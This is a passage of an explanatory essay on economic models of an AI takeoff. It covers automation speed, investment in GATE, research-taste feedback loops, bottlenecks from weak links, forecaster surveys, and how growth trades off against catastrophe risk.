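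This robustness is less reassuring than it sounds, because growth at a given level of automation depends on how quickly automation is advancing. Under the formula above, with an unchanged capital stock, going from 30 to 40 per cent automation within a year raises output by about 29 per cent if workers can change tasks freely and 17 per cent if they can't change tasks. If automation advances by only two percentage points that year, output rises by 5 per cent even when workers can change tasks freely. Limits on workers changing tasks therefore matter less here than the speed of automation, which in GATE depends on how much the world invests.

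### A $25 trillion mistake?

The idealised planner in *GATE* makes all the investment decisions. Each year, it divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. The software adjusts these choices until it can't find a change that would make people better off. The plan typically covers 80 years, though the calculation extends twice as far ahead. The planner knows that full automation is coming and what it will be worth. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value, so a delay of a few years is very expensive.

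The planner responds by investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 per cent of world output. This investment draws resources away from ordinary capital before AI generates much value, as Epoch AI explained when it announced *GATE*. The friction on research returns barely changes the initial amount, but adding uncertain investors lowers it to about 15 per cent of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare the $25 trillion with Stargate, OpenAI's plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, and admit that they can't identify the main reason for the discrepancy. They suggest that the world may be investing too little, but also that investors may see something important that GATE gets wrong.

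The second explanation deserves more weight than it gets. GATE's first prediction was wrong by a very large factor, and its later ones build on it. An economy that invests a fiftieth as much in AI will take longer to automate each further share of tasks and will grow more slowly at every level of automation. GATE is more useful for showing that automation could fund its own acceleration than for predicting when this would happen.

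Epoch AI recommends something similar. It presented the growth rates, between 2 and 20 times the usual 3 per cent during the period of automation, as a qualitative description of how the process works, not a precise forecast. GATE leaves out several things that could slow growth: the robots that physical work would require, the data that training might run short of, and the time firms need to adopt new technology. It also leaves out effects that could speed growth up, above all any contribution of AI to general productivity. Potlogea and Ho point out that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks until the results look plausible is, at some stage, just forcing the model to give the expected answer.

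### Coding first, then judgement

The AI Futures Model doesn't include the rest of the economy. It follows one leading AI project and divides the automation of its research into stages:

- An automated coder can replace the project's entire coding staff, using no more than 5 per cent of its computing power.
- A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human researcher in research taste. Human researchers are then obsolete.
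- A superintelligence is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The loop resembles Davidson's. More effective compute improves AI's coding and its research taste. Both speed up research, which raises effective compute again. But the supply of computing power for experiments limits what faster coding can achieve. Once AI writes all the code, taste matters more, because a researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment.

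The date of the automated coder comes from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. It depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon requires less progress than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that this input alone could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the input's value. If we keep Daniel Kokotajlo's other inputs but assume that each doubling is equally hard, the automated coder arrives five years later, in 2034. If the time horizon also doubles every four months, as it recently has, the automated coder arrives in 2030.

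Changes to the model's structure have had effects of the same size. Its median date for a superhuman coder is about five years later than that of the simpler model behind *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller benefit from AI before coding is fully automatic. The old model left out diminishing returns and assumed that AI would speed up research more during that period. The project attributes one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, a limited supply of experiments, and new values for various inputs.

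### How often the takeoff is fast

After that, the speed of takeoff depends largely on a race between taste and diminishing returns. Let m be the number of times AI's research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let β measure how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If only taste improves, each doubling of the research speed-up takes

2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. The median values are β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, which gives the 20 per cent lengthening mentioned earlier. The ratio m/β does the same job as r, the returns to software research, and its median value is 0.79, slightly below the lowest central estimate from the history of computing.

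The table shows how much depends on m, assuming that β stays at its median value, the first doubling takes four months and computing power doesn't grow.

| m | Each doubling takes | Time until research is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 49% longer than the last | 36 years |
| 0.248 (median) | 21% longer | 9 years |
| 0.315 | as long as the last | 3.3 years |
| 0.40 | 14% less time | 1.9 years |
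| 0.65 | 30% less time | 1.1 years |

Raising m by about a quarter from its median is enough to cross the threshold. The AI Futures Project estimates m indirectly, from AI's progress on other measures, so an error of that size would be unsurprising.

With Eli Lifland's inputs, the median run takes about five years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence. The transition takes less than three years in 43 per cent of runs, but taste alone can sustain an acceleration in only 38 per cent. At least some runs therefore have a fast takeoff even though taste alone could not sustain one, because a growing supply of chips and better coding also help.

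In January 2026, a correction to the published comparison with *AI 2027* made the new model's takeoff slightly slower. METR's simpler model can't serve as a check on this part of the forecast, because it treats taste and software engineering as a single skill and doesn't cover what happens after AI takes over the research.

### Which imposed shock comes closest?

Each model produces a different kind of curve, so the best substitute differs too.

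| Model | What the equations produce | Closest imposed shock |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | The share of cognitive work AI can do rises from 20 to 100 per cent in about three years | Faster automation for three years, by about 27 percentage points a year |
| GATE | Economic growth climbs over roughly a decade as automation spreads | A growth-rate shock to output, phased in |
| AI Futures Model | AI research speeds up until it nears the limits of intelligence, or slows down and waits for more chips | A pulse to AI capability, with a length drawn at random |

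How much detail of Davidson's curve is worth keeping depends on the simulation's time step. A simulation that covers a thousand years can treat three years as an instant and use a level shock. An annual model of the labour market needs a separate step for each of the three years, because workers who lose their jobs in the first year may find others that AI can't do until the third. Both should include the effects of earlier AI, because AI that can do a fifth of all work could already have a large effect on the economy. A simulation in which nothing happens before the breakthrough therefore starts the takeoff from the wrong economic conditions.

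GATE's curve would be the easiest for an economic model to copy. The growth rate should level off once AI can do everything, because people are no longer the scarce input, and capital and AI labour can expand together. Suppose, to take round numbers, that growth climbs evenly from 3 to 30 per cent over ten years and then stays at 30. The table compares output on this path with output under three simpler shocks, all imposed in year 5 and chosen to give the same output in year 10. Output starts at 1, and growth compounds continuously.

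| Path | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise in growth | 1.6 | 5.2 | 23 |
| Growth-rate shock of 27 points | 1.2 | 5.2 | 23 |
| Pulse of 27 points for five years | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Level shock, 3.9 times | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

A growth-rate shock that comes halfway through the climb matches the gradual path from year 10 onwards, but its output in year 5 is almost 30 per cent too low. The level shock gives far too much output at first and far too little later. A pulse makes sense only if the modeller believes that something outside GATE, such as a shortage of energy or land, would end the boom.

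A shock to output does not reproduce the investment boom that precedes the growth, which in GATE takes 24 per cent of world output for AI. The paper puts gross saving at about 27 per cent of world output. If the planner took all the AI investment out of saving, 3 per cent would remain for other investment. Buildings, roads and ordinary machines lose about 6.5 per cent of their value a year, so the world's stock of them would shrink by almost 6 per cent a year. If the money came out of consumption instead, people would consume a third less. The planner can mix the two, but consumption or other investment must fall before anybody benefits from the breakthrough. A modeller who imposes the shock can add these losses by hand, as a few years of lower consumption or less ordinary investment before T.

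Expecting a breakthrough can raise or lower saving beforehand, depending on whether the technology is exogenous. Benzell and Ye's model also gives people foresight, but announcing faster automation slows capital formation until mid-century. The better technology arrives on schedule whatever anyone does, so people who expect to be rich later can spend more now. In GATE, investment brings full automation closer, which gives the planner a strong reason to save.

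A modeller using the AI Futures Model could draw the pulse's length at random in line with its simulations, with a 26 per cent chance of less than a year, 17 per cent for one to three years and 57 per cent for more than three. The modeller shouldn't draw the date separately. Of the simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 per cent have a feedback at least as strong as *AI 2027* assumed, compared with 17 per cent of all simulations, partly because the same inputs speed up research before and after the coder arrives. Independent draws would produce too few futures with an early, fast breakthrough, which leave society the least time to prepare. Kokotajlo isn't sure that the link is real. He argues that a late breakthrough might also be extremely fast, because so many chips would have accumulated by then.

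None of these substitutes covers a boom that ends in disappointment. If a modeller deletes an imposed breakthrough, the simulated society continues on its old path. But a real society that had invested heavily for years would be left with data centres it couldn't use and less of everything else. GATE comes close to representing this, because its investors allow for the possibility that automation will stop at 30 per cent of tasks. However, the true path in GATE always ends in full automation, so it never simulates that outcome.

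## How much of a jump in AI capability reaches the economy?

In Davidson's model, effective compute determines both how much AI research AI can do and how much of the economy's other work it can do, so a breakthrough in research is also a breakthrough for the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two abilities, calling a capability narrow if it helps find better AI algorithms and broad if it helps produce economic output. An enormous jump in narrow capability could still leave GDP close to its old path.

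### Abilities that feed the loop and abilities that don't

Better algorithms raise broad capabilities too, but the benefit may shrink as the algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues express this as another elasticity, the percentage change in the benefit for each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency. They add it to the total strength of the loops, and broad capabilities accelerate only if the sum is above 1.

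In an invented example, the loops have a total strength of 1.2 and the extra elasticity is −0.3, so the sum is 0.9. After algorithmic efficiency has doubled ten times, algorithms are improving four times as fast as they were at the start, but broad capabilities are improving only half as fast as they were.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in work that a computer can check quickly, such as software, games and mathematics. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Other practical work may need data that AI companies don't have. AI might then solve famous mathematical problems and find new materials through computational chemistry, but barely speed up messier fields.

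They admit that the division is a strong simplification, since better coding also has economic value. A narrow system optimized for benchmark scores could also happen to find an algorithm that learns from very few examples, and the gains would then spread quickly to other work.

### The same gain with different bottlenecks

Even a jump in broad capability can get stuck. Let AI make work A times as productive in tasks that account for 30 per cent of the economy, while nothing else changes. If the elasticity of substitution between these tasks and the rest is 0.5, output relative to its old level is

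1/(0.3/A + 0.7)

With an elasticity of 1, it is A^0.3. The table gives the results, along with those for an elasticity of 0.25.

| Productivity in AI's tasks | Output, elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| 10 times | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 1.13 | 1.42 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | 1.13 | 1.43 | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of 0.25, doubling productivity delivers most of the available gain, and at 0.5, a tenfold improvement does. Larger jumps keep producing substantially larger gains only when the elasticity is 1.

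The elasticity of substitution between tasks affects how much a modeller needs to worry about forecasts of a software explosion. In Davidson and Houlden's two benchmark outcomes, AI software becomes over 300 times and over 3 billion times as efficient as it would have been on its old path. Even if all of that gain became productivity in AI's tasks, output at an elasticity of 0.5 would differ by little more than 0.1% between the two outcomes. At an elasticity of 1, output would be 5.5 times its old level in the first outcome and about 700 times in the second.

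Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the American economy. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". If productivity becomes infinite in tasks with a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of GDP, so infinite productivity there would raise GDP by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, the gain is about 18 per cent with their preferred σ of 0.3. With a σ of 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

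These figures leave everybody in their old jobs, which is odd for people whose work a machine now does for free. If the cognitive workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the 18 per cent would become about 48 per cent. (This assumes that both groups earn a third of GDP and that capital stays where it is.)

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) go further in *Explosive growth from AI automation* and let every input move to the tasks that AI can't do. If all tasks start out equally important, their factor is (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)). The next table compares the two formulas, assuming unlimited productivity in the automated tasks.

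| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.3, inputs stay | σ = 0.3, inputs move | σ = 0.5, inputs stay | σ = 0.5, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 times | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

How many tasks AI can do therefore matters far more than how well it does them, and the last few tasks matter most.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks is disputed. Erdil and Besiroglu cite US estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour, and doubt that the elasticity is below about a third, a level that would block massive gains. But Jones and Tonetti point out that capital and labour substitute for each other more easily than tasks do, because firms can respond to high wages by automating another task. Estimates for capital and labour would then be too high for tasks. Even so, Jones and Tonetti's lower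 value allows a 27-fold gain if AI takes over 90 per cent of tasks and all inputs can move between tasks.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth as Potlogea and Ho. They think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even, and they offer three arguments.

The first is about returns to scale. Let r be the returns to research, now measured for the productivity of the whole economy, and let b be the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that investment can produce rise by 1 per cent. Growth accelerates without limit if r + b is above 1. The estimate of r, about 0.32, comes from earlier research on American productivity. Today, investment can produce machines but not workers, so b is roughly capital's share of income, or 0.4, and the sum is about 0.7. If AI and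 robots could replace workers, investment could produce nearly all inputs, so b would be close to 1 and the sum about 1.3.

Their second argument needs no technological progress at all. AI workers could simply multiply faster than people do. In their model, an economy that saves a fraction s of its output grows by more than 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimate that an AI worker costs $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. The required saving rate is then 20 per cent, which is ordinary. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. If hardware prices fall at the rate they cite, they would offset that tenfold increase in a little over eight years.

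The third argument is the level effect in the table above. A hundredfold gain in output spread over ten years means growth of 58 per cent a year. If the gain takes more than about 17 years, average growth falls below 30 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, because nobody knows what share of tasks would resist automation or how long the change would take. They also warn against assuming unlimited AI labour. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

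One objection is that more workers don't necessarily make anyone richer. Doubling the world's population might double output but leave income per head unchanged. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this, but reply that average incomes could rise enormously without any new technology if everyone in a country lived as its wealthiest residents do now.

### The case against, and the replies

Computing is the best historical example of a huge jump in capability with a small effect on growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. American growth stayed near 2 per cent a year over that period. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that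 growth will accelerate only once the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

One reply is that computers took over a limited set of tasks, whereas AI companies are trying to automate the rest. Jones and Tonetti's historical analysis partly supports this. They estimate that 87 per cent of the productivity growth in American private business since 1950 would not have happened if machines had improved just as much but taken on no new tasks.

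They then simulate a future economy in which automation helps produce both goods and ideas. In one version, machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, where their productivity has grown 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of human workers. Income per person in 2060 is then only 13 per cent above its old trend. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people have to keep doing some essential tasks.

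The fast version starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual American rate, so it does not describe the present economy. Both versions also rest on uncertain estimates of past automation. Jones and Tonetti measured it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, and they call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their lower estimate of the machines' lead in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

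Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to the economists' belief in weak links. But people who accept weak links can still disagree about when automation will arrive. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

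The economist William Nordhaus reasoned that if an economic singularity were approaching, capital's share of income should be rising towards 100 per cent and productivity growth should be speeding up. He looked for these early signs in economic statistics and concluded that the singularity was not near.

Such tests can detect an acceleration only once it has begun to affect the statistics. In Jones and Tonetti's slower version, the path that ends in explosive growth and the path that ends in stagnation look the same for 75 years. Capital's share of income isn't a reliable signal either, because in their central case it stays at about 36 per cent while growth accelerates. Nordhaus's result is therefore good evidence against an explosion already under way, but weak evidence about what would happen if AI could replace workers.

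### When AI can do everything

Automating production may matter more for the economy than automating AI research, which gets most of the attention in arguments about takeoff. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the economic models and find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth on its own, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

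Erdil and Besiroglu's first argument shows why. Their equation already assumes that money can buy research directly, as it could if AI did all the research. If production still needs people, r + b is about 0.7, which is too low for explosive growth. Automating research alone would make growth explosive only if r were above about 0.6. Most estimates of r for AI software are near 1 or higher, so software could improve explosively without explosive growth in the economy.

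Physical work therefore strongly affects the result, and the price of robots matters as much as the quality of the AI. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of their cost estimate, though they mention that an industrial spot-welding robot costs about $100,000. If every $15,000 AI worker needed one, the saving rate required in their model would rise from 20 to 83 per cent. Mass production would presumably make robots much cheaper, but it is hard to predict by how much.

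Jones and Tonetti distinguish three long-run outcomes. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If some tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5 per cent a year. If the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth either explodes or settles at a steady rate, depending on how strongly ideas and automation reinforce each other. In the slower of their two simulations, that steady rate is 19 per cent a year, but the economy takes a very long time to approach it.

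Even a small share of tasks that still need humans can limit the gain in output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3 and inputs do not move between tasks, infinite productivity in 95 per cent of the economy raises output only 3.6-fold. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

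A law can create a weak link, as a technical limit can. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth because the rewards for evading it would be large. They cite England's attempts to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country during the Industrial Revolution, which smugglers defeated. But England wanted to keep the machines for itself, so its failure is weak evidence about a country that requires human judges and nurses at home. Such a rule would slow growth without restricting AI development.

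However, pressure would grow to repeal a law that reserved a few services for people. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines do almost everything and people are still essential for the rest, labour's share of income rises towards 100 per cent. Voters would spend a growing share of their income on the reserved services.

Explosive growth would also end at some point. In an earlier version of their review (Global Priorities Institute, 2021), Trammell and Korinek note that land or energy could become binding limits. They also list slower growth among the possible effects of AI. A simulation that uses explosive growth needs an explicit limit, such as land or energy.

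### From written code to used software

Software development offers the clearest test so far of how much of a productivity gain remains after the later stages of production. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that private use of AI would not distort the comparison.

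| Output per developer | After adopting all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues find that this pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, such as reviewing code and preparing a release.

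Most of the extra software has not gained users either. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new applications in their first three months hasn't increased in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data don't show which.

The study has limits as a guide to the whole economy. It isn't a randomised experiment, although tests with non-AI tools and the timing of model launches support its conclusions. It largely misses software that companies write for their own use, and an elasticity for the stages of software production may not apply between industries such as law and construction. The share of the gain in commits that carries through to releases could rise if AI learns to review code reliably, but newer tools haven't raised it so far. Autocomplete, the earliest tool,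 raised commits by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent, whereas all the tools together raised commits by 180 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) finds an even smaller effect on output. It used a classifier to detect AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 developers and estimated that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. The resulting rise in code contributions was 3.6 per cent, and experienced programmers accounted for nearly all of it.

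Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and others, in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If productivity means output per worker, these forecasts imply that AI would reduce employment by about 0.6 per cent.

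GDP probably understates the benefits. In choice experiments that Cunningham and colleagues also cite, Erik Brynjolfsson and others asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that chatbots are worth well more to users than AI companies earn. Because that extra value doesn't pay for more chips, it would not strengthen the economic loop in a model like GATE.

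### What forecasters expect if progress is rapid

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger and colleagues, 2026) asked five groups for forecasts of the American economy: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the general public. Each group's median unconditional forecast was growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with around 1.7 per cent in official and private long-run forecasts.

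Respondents also gave forecasts for particular scenarios. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports what they expected if it happened:

| | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
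|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Growth of total factor productivity | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

A simulation that tracked only unemployment would miss most of the job losses here, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The unemployment and labor force participation rates together imply that about 60 of every 100 adults had a job in 2025 and about 52 would in 2050.

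Some of that decline would happen anyway as the population ages. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives the economists' forecast for slow AI progress as 59.2 per cent participation in 2050, so rapid progress accounts for about four percentage points of the decline. Their uncertainty is large. In the rapid scenario, the 10th percentile is 45.5 per cent and the 90th is 61 per cent.

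AI experts expect faster growth than economists do, but not explosive growth. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* puts their median forecast for annual growth in the rapid scenario at 3.7 per cent in 2030 and 5.3 per cent in 2050. At 5.3 per cent a year, output doubles in about 13 years. Most of the disagreement among the experts comes from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, so better forecasts of AI capability wouldn't settle it.

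With the economists' 3.5 per cent growth, GDP in 2050 would be 25 per cent larger than in their unconditional forecast, which already includes some AI. With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of that size if productivity becomes infinite in tasks that earn about 40 per cent of GDP and nobody changes jobs. That share seems low for a world where machines have outperformed people at most tasks for twenty years, unless firms adopt them very slowly or the law restricts their use.

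It is also hard to make a sensible forecast for an unprecedented scenario that one considers unlikely. But in the rapid scenario AI can do most tasks, not all of them, and the theoretical case for explosive growth is strongest when it can do all of them. Someone could consistently accept both the economists' forecast of 3.5 per cent for 2050 and Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of explosive growth by 2100, provided that the last weak links don't disappear until after 2050.

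## When is the breakthrough also a hazard?

The growth figures so far assume that nothing goes badly wrong. Calling the breakthrough a positive shock is also an assumption, because the AI that speeds up growth could make a catastrophe more likely. A simulation can let the hazard rate change with technology or keep it fixed, as Blanco and colleagues do.

### The average outcome and the typical one

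Suppose economic output starts at 1, and a breakthrough raises its growth from 2 to 7 per cent a year but brings a 2 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that permanently ends the economy.

| After | Output without breakthrough | Output with breakthrough, if society survives | Chance of surviving | Average output with breakthrough | Median output with breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
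| 25 years | 1.6 | 5.4 | 60% | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| 50 years | 2.7 | 29 | 36% | 10.7 | 0 |
| 100 years | 7.2 | 868 | 13% | 115 | 0 |

Average output after the breakthrough grows by 4.9 per cent a year and is higher than on the old path at every date. But from year 35 onwards, more than half of the simulated societies no longer exist, so median output is zero. After a century, the average comes entirely from the 13 per cent of runs in which society happened to survive.

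Uncertainty about the hazard changes the typical outcome too. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 4 per cent, its average is still 2 per cent, but 56 per cent of runs survive for 50 years and the median outcome is back at 29.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Average output gives the 868th unit the same weight as the first. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, drops that assumption and asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of killing everybody. Society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each, so the ratio today is roughly 6. If g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, and society should continue until people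 are rich enough for the ratio to reach 10.

How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2. With γ at 1, society uses the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. With γ at 2, society stops using it after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57 per cent and the accumulated chance of extinction is 4 per cent.

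If δ is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is only 5, and society shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever of these values γ has. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so his rule is more useful for finding a break-even point. With the five extra points of growth in the example above, the rule gives a maximum hazard of about 0.8 per cent a year, so society should turn down a breakthrough that looked excellent on average.

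His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at adoption. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting if growth would otherwise be 2 per cent a year.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even a singularity is worth little extra risk when γ is 2 or more, because wellbeing then has an upper limit. With γ at 2 and Jones's other numbers, the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum wellbeing. Infinite consumption would add only the remaining seventh, and ordinary growth would provide part of that anyway.

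This limit doesn't apply to longer lives. Jones supposes that AI cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. With his discount rate, this raises the value of survival by a third, enough to justify a 25 per cent risk even with no extra consumption. People who care more about the distant future accept less risk for extra consumption, but they may accept much more for longer lives, since every later generation would also benefit.

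Jones leaves out spending on AI safety and the option of waiting until the risk has fallen. His calculation also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would reject that equivalence, and a simulation should distinguish the two cases because their average output could be similar even though their typical outcomes differ.

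### The case that faster growth is safer

In Jones's model, a society that stops using AI is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reject this starting point. Nuclear weapons already exist, and a society that froze its technology today would face the same hazard every year until a catastrophe happened. If the hazard depends on the level of technology A, which they call state risk, the total is

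X = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA

and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. For example, a society that spends 50 years at levels with a hazard of 1 per cent a year has a 61 per cent chance of getting through. If it covers the same ground in ten years, the chance is 90 per cent.

This works only if the hazard eventually falls fast enough for X to be finite. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration can't change that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard to fall because safety is a luxury good. As people get richer, they miss a given sacrifice of consumption less and have a more valuable future to protect. The hazard first rises with technology, then declines as society gives up consumption to reduce it. In their model, long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1.

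In the worked example, a level shock raises technology by 22 per cent, equal to ten years of growth at 2 per cent, when the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year. The chance of long-run survival rises by 0.7 percentage points from about 65 per cent. The gain is small because the ten skipped years would have carried only about 1 per cent of risk.

So a γ above 1 makes society cautious about AI in Jones's model and willing to spend on safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. The main disagreement is over what happens if progress stops. In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

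### When speed itself is dangerous

The argument is weaker if the danger comes from introducing new technology rather than from having it. Suppose the hazard is proportional to (dA/dt)^ζ. Speeding up progress by a factor of s then multiplies the risk from crossing a given range of technology by s^(ζ−1). At ten times the speed, the risk falls by two-thirds if ζ is 0.5, stays the same if ζ is 1, and more than triples if ζ is 1.5.

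For an instantaneous jump, this formula gives no risk if ζ is below 1 and certain catastrophe if ζ is above 1. A modeller who imposes a level shock should therefore give it an explicit one-time risk, as Jones does in his second model. If the model includes only state risk, the jump avoids all the risk of the intermediate states, so fast takeoffs look safe by construction.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good policy response relaxes the condition considerably. Once society is already paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if

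ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

where β is the percentage by which the hazard falls when society reduces its exposure to risky technology by 1 per cent, at a cost in consumption. With their example values, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, ζ could be anything below 5. They caution that the model exaggerates one advantage of speed, since it lets a single safety effort cover several simultaneous experiments. Monitoring waste water for new diseases works like that, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

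Safety measures that take a fixed number of years can reverse the result. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, the hazard rate is A/(1+t)², where A is the level of technology, so protection improves at the same rate over time however fast technology advances. If A grows as (1+t)^0.5, the total hazard over all time, X, is 2 and society has a 14 per cent chance of surviving forever. If A grows as (1+t)^1.5, the chance is zero.

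Research on AI safety may be of this kind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a takeoff in which half the danger comes from the level of capability and half from the speed of the jump. It assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe without a pause, with three-quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months. If safety research is left out of the calculation, halving the speed of the takeoff would double the danger from the level of capability and leave the other half unchanged, raising the chance of catastrophe to 88 per cent. But in the paper's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to 36 per cent of what it would have been. If that reduction applied to the whole takeoff, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 39 per cent, not counting any danger during the extra year.

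| Source of the danger | Effect of faster progress on total risk |
|---|---|
| The level of technology, with a hazard that eventually falls fast enough | Lower |
| The level of technology, with a hazard that never falls enough | None from a temporary acceleration |
| Each new technology, at a fixed risk (ζ = 1) | None, unless society stops before the dangerous ones |
| Introducing technology quickly (ζ above 1) | Higher, unless safety policy responds strongly enough |
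| The level of technology, with protection that takes calendar time | Possibly higher |

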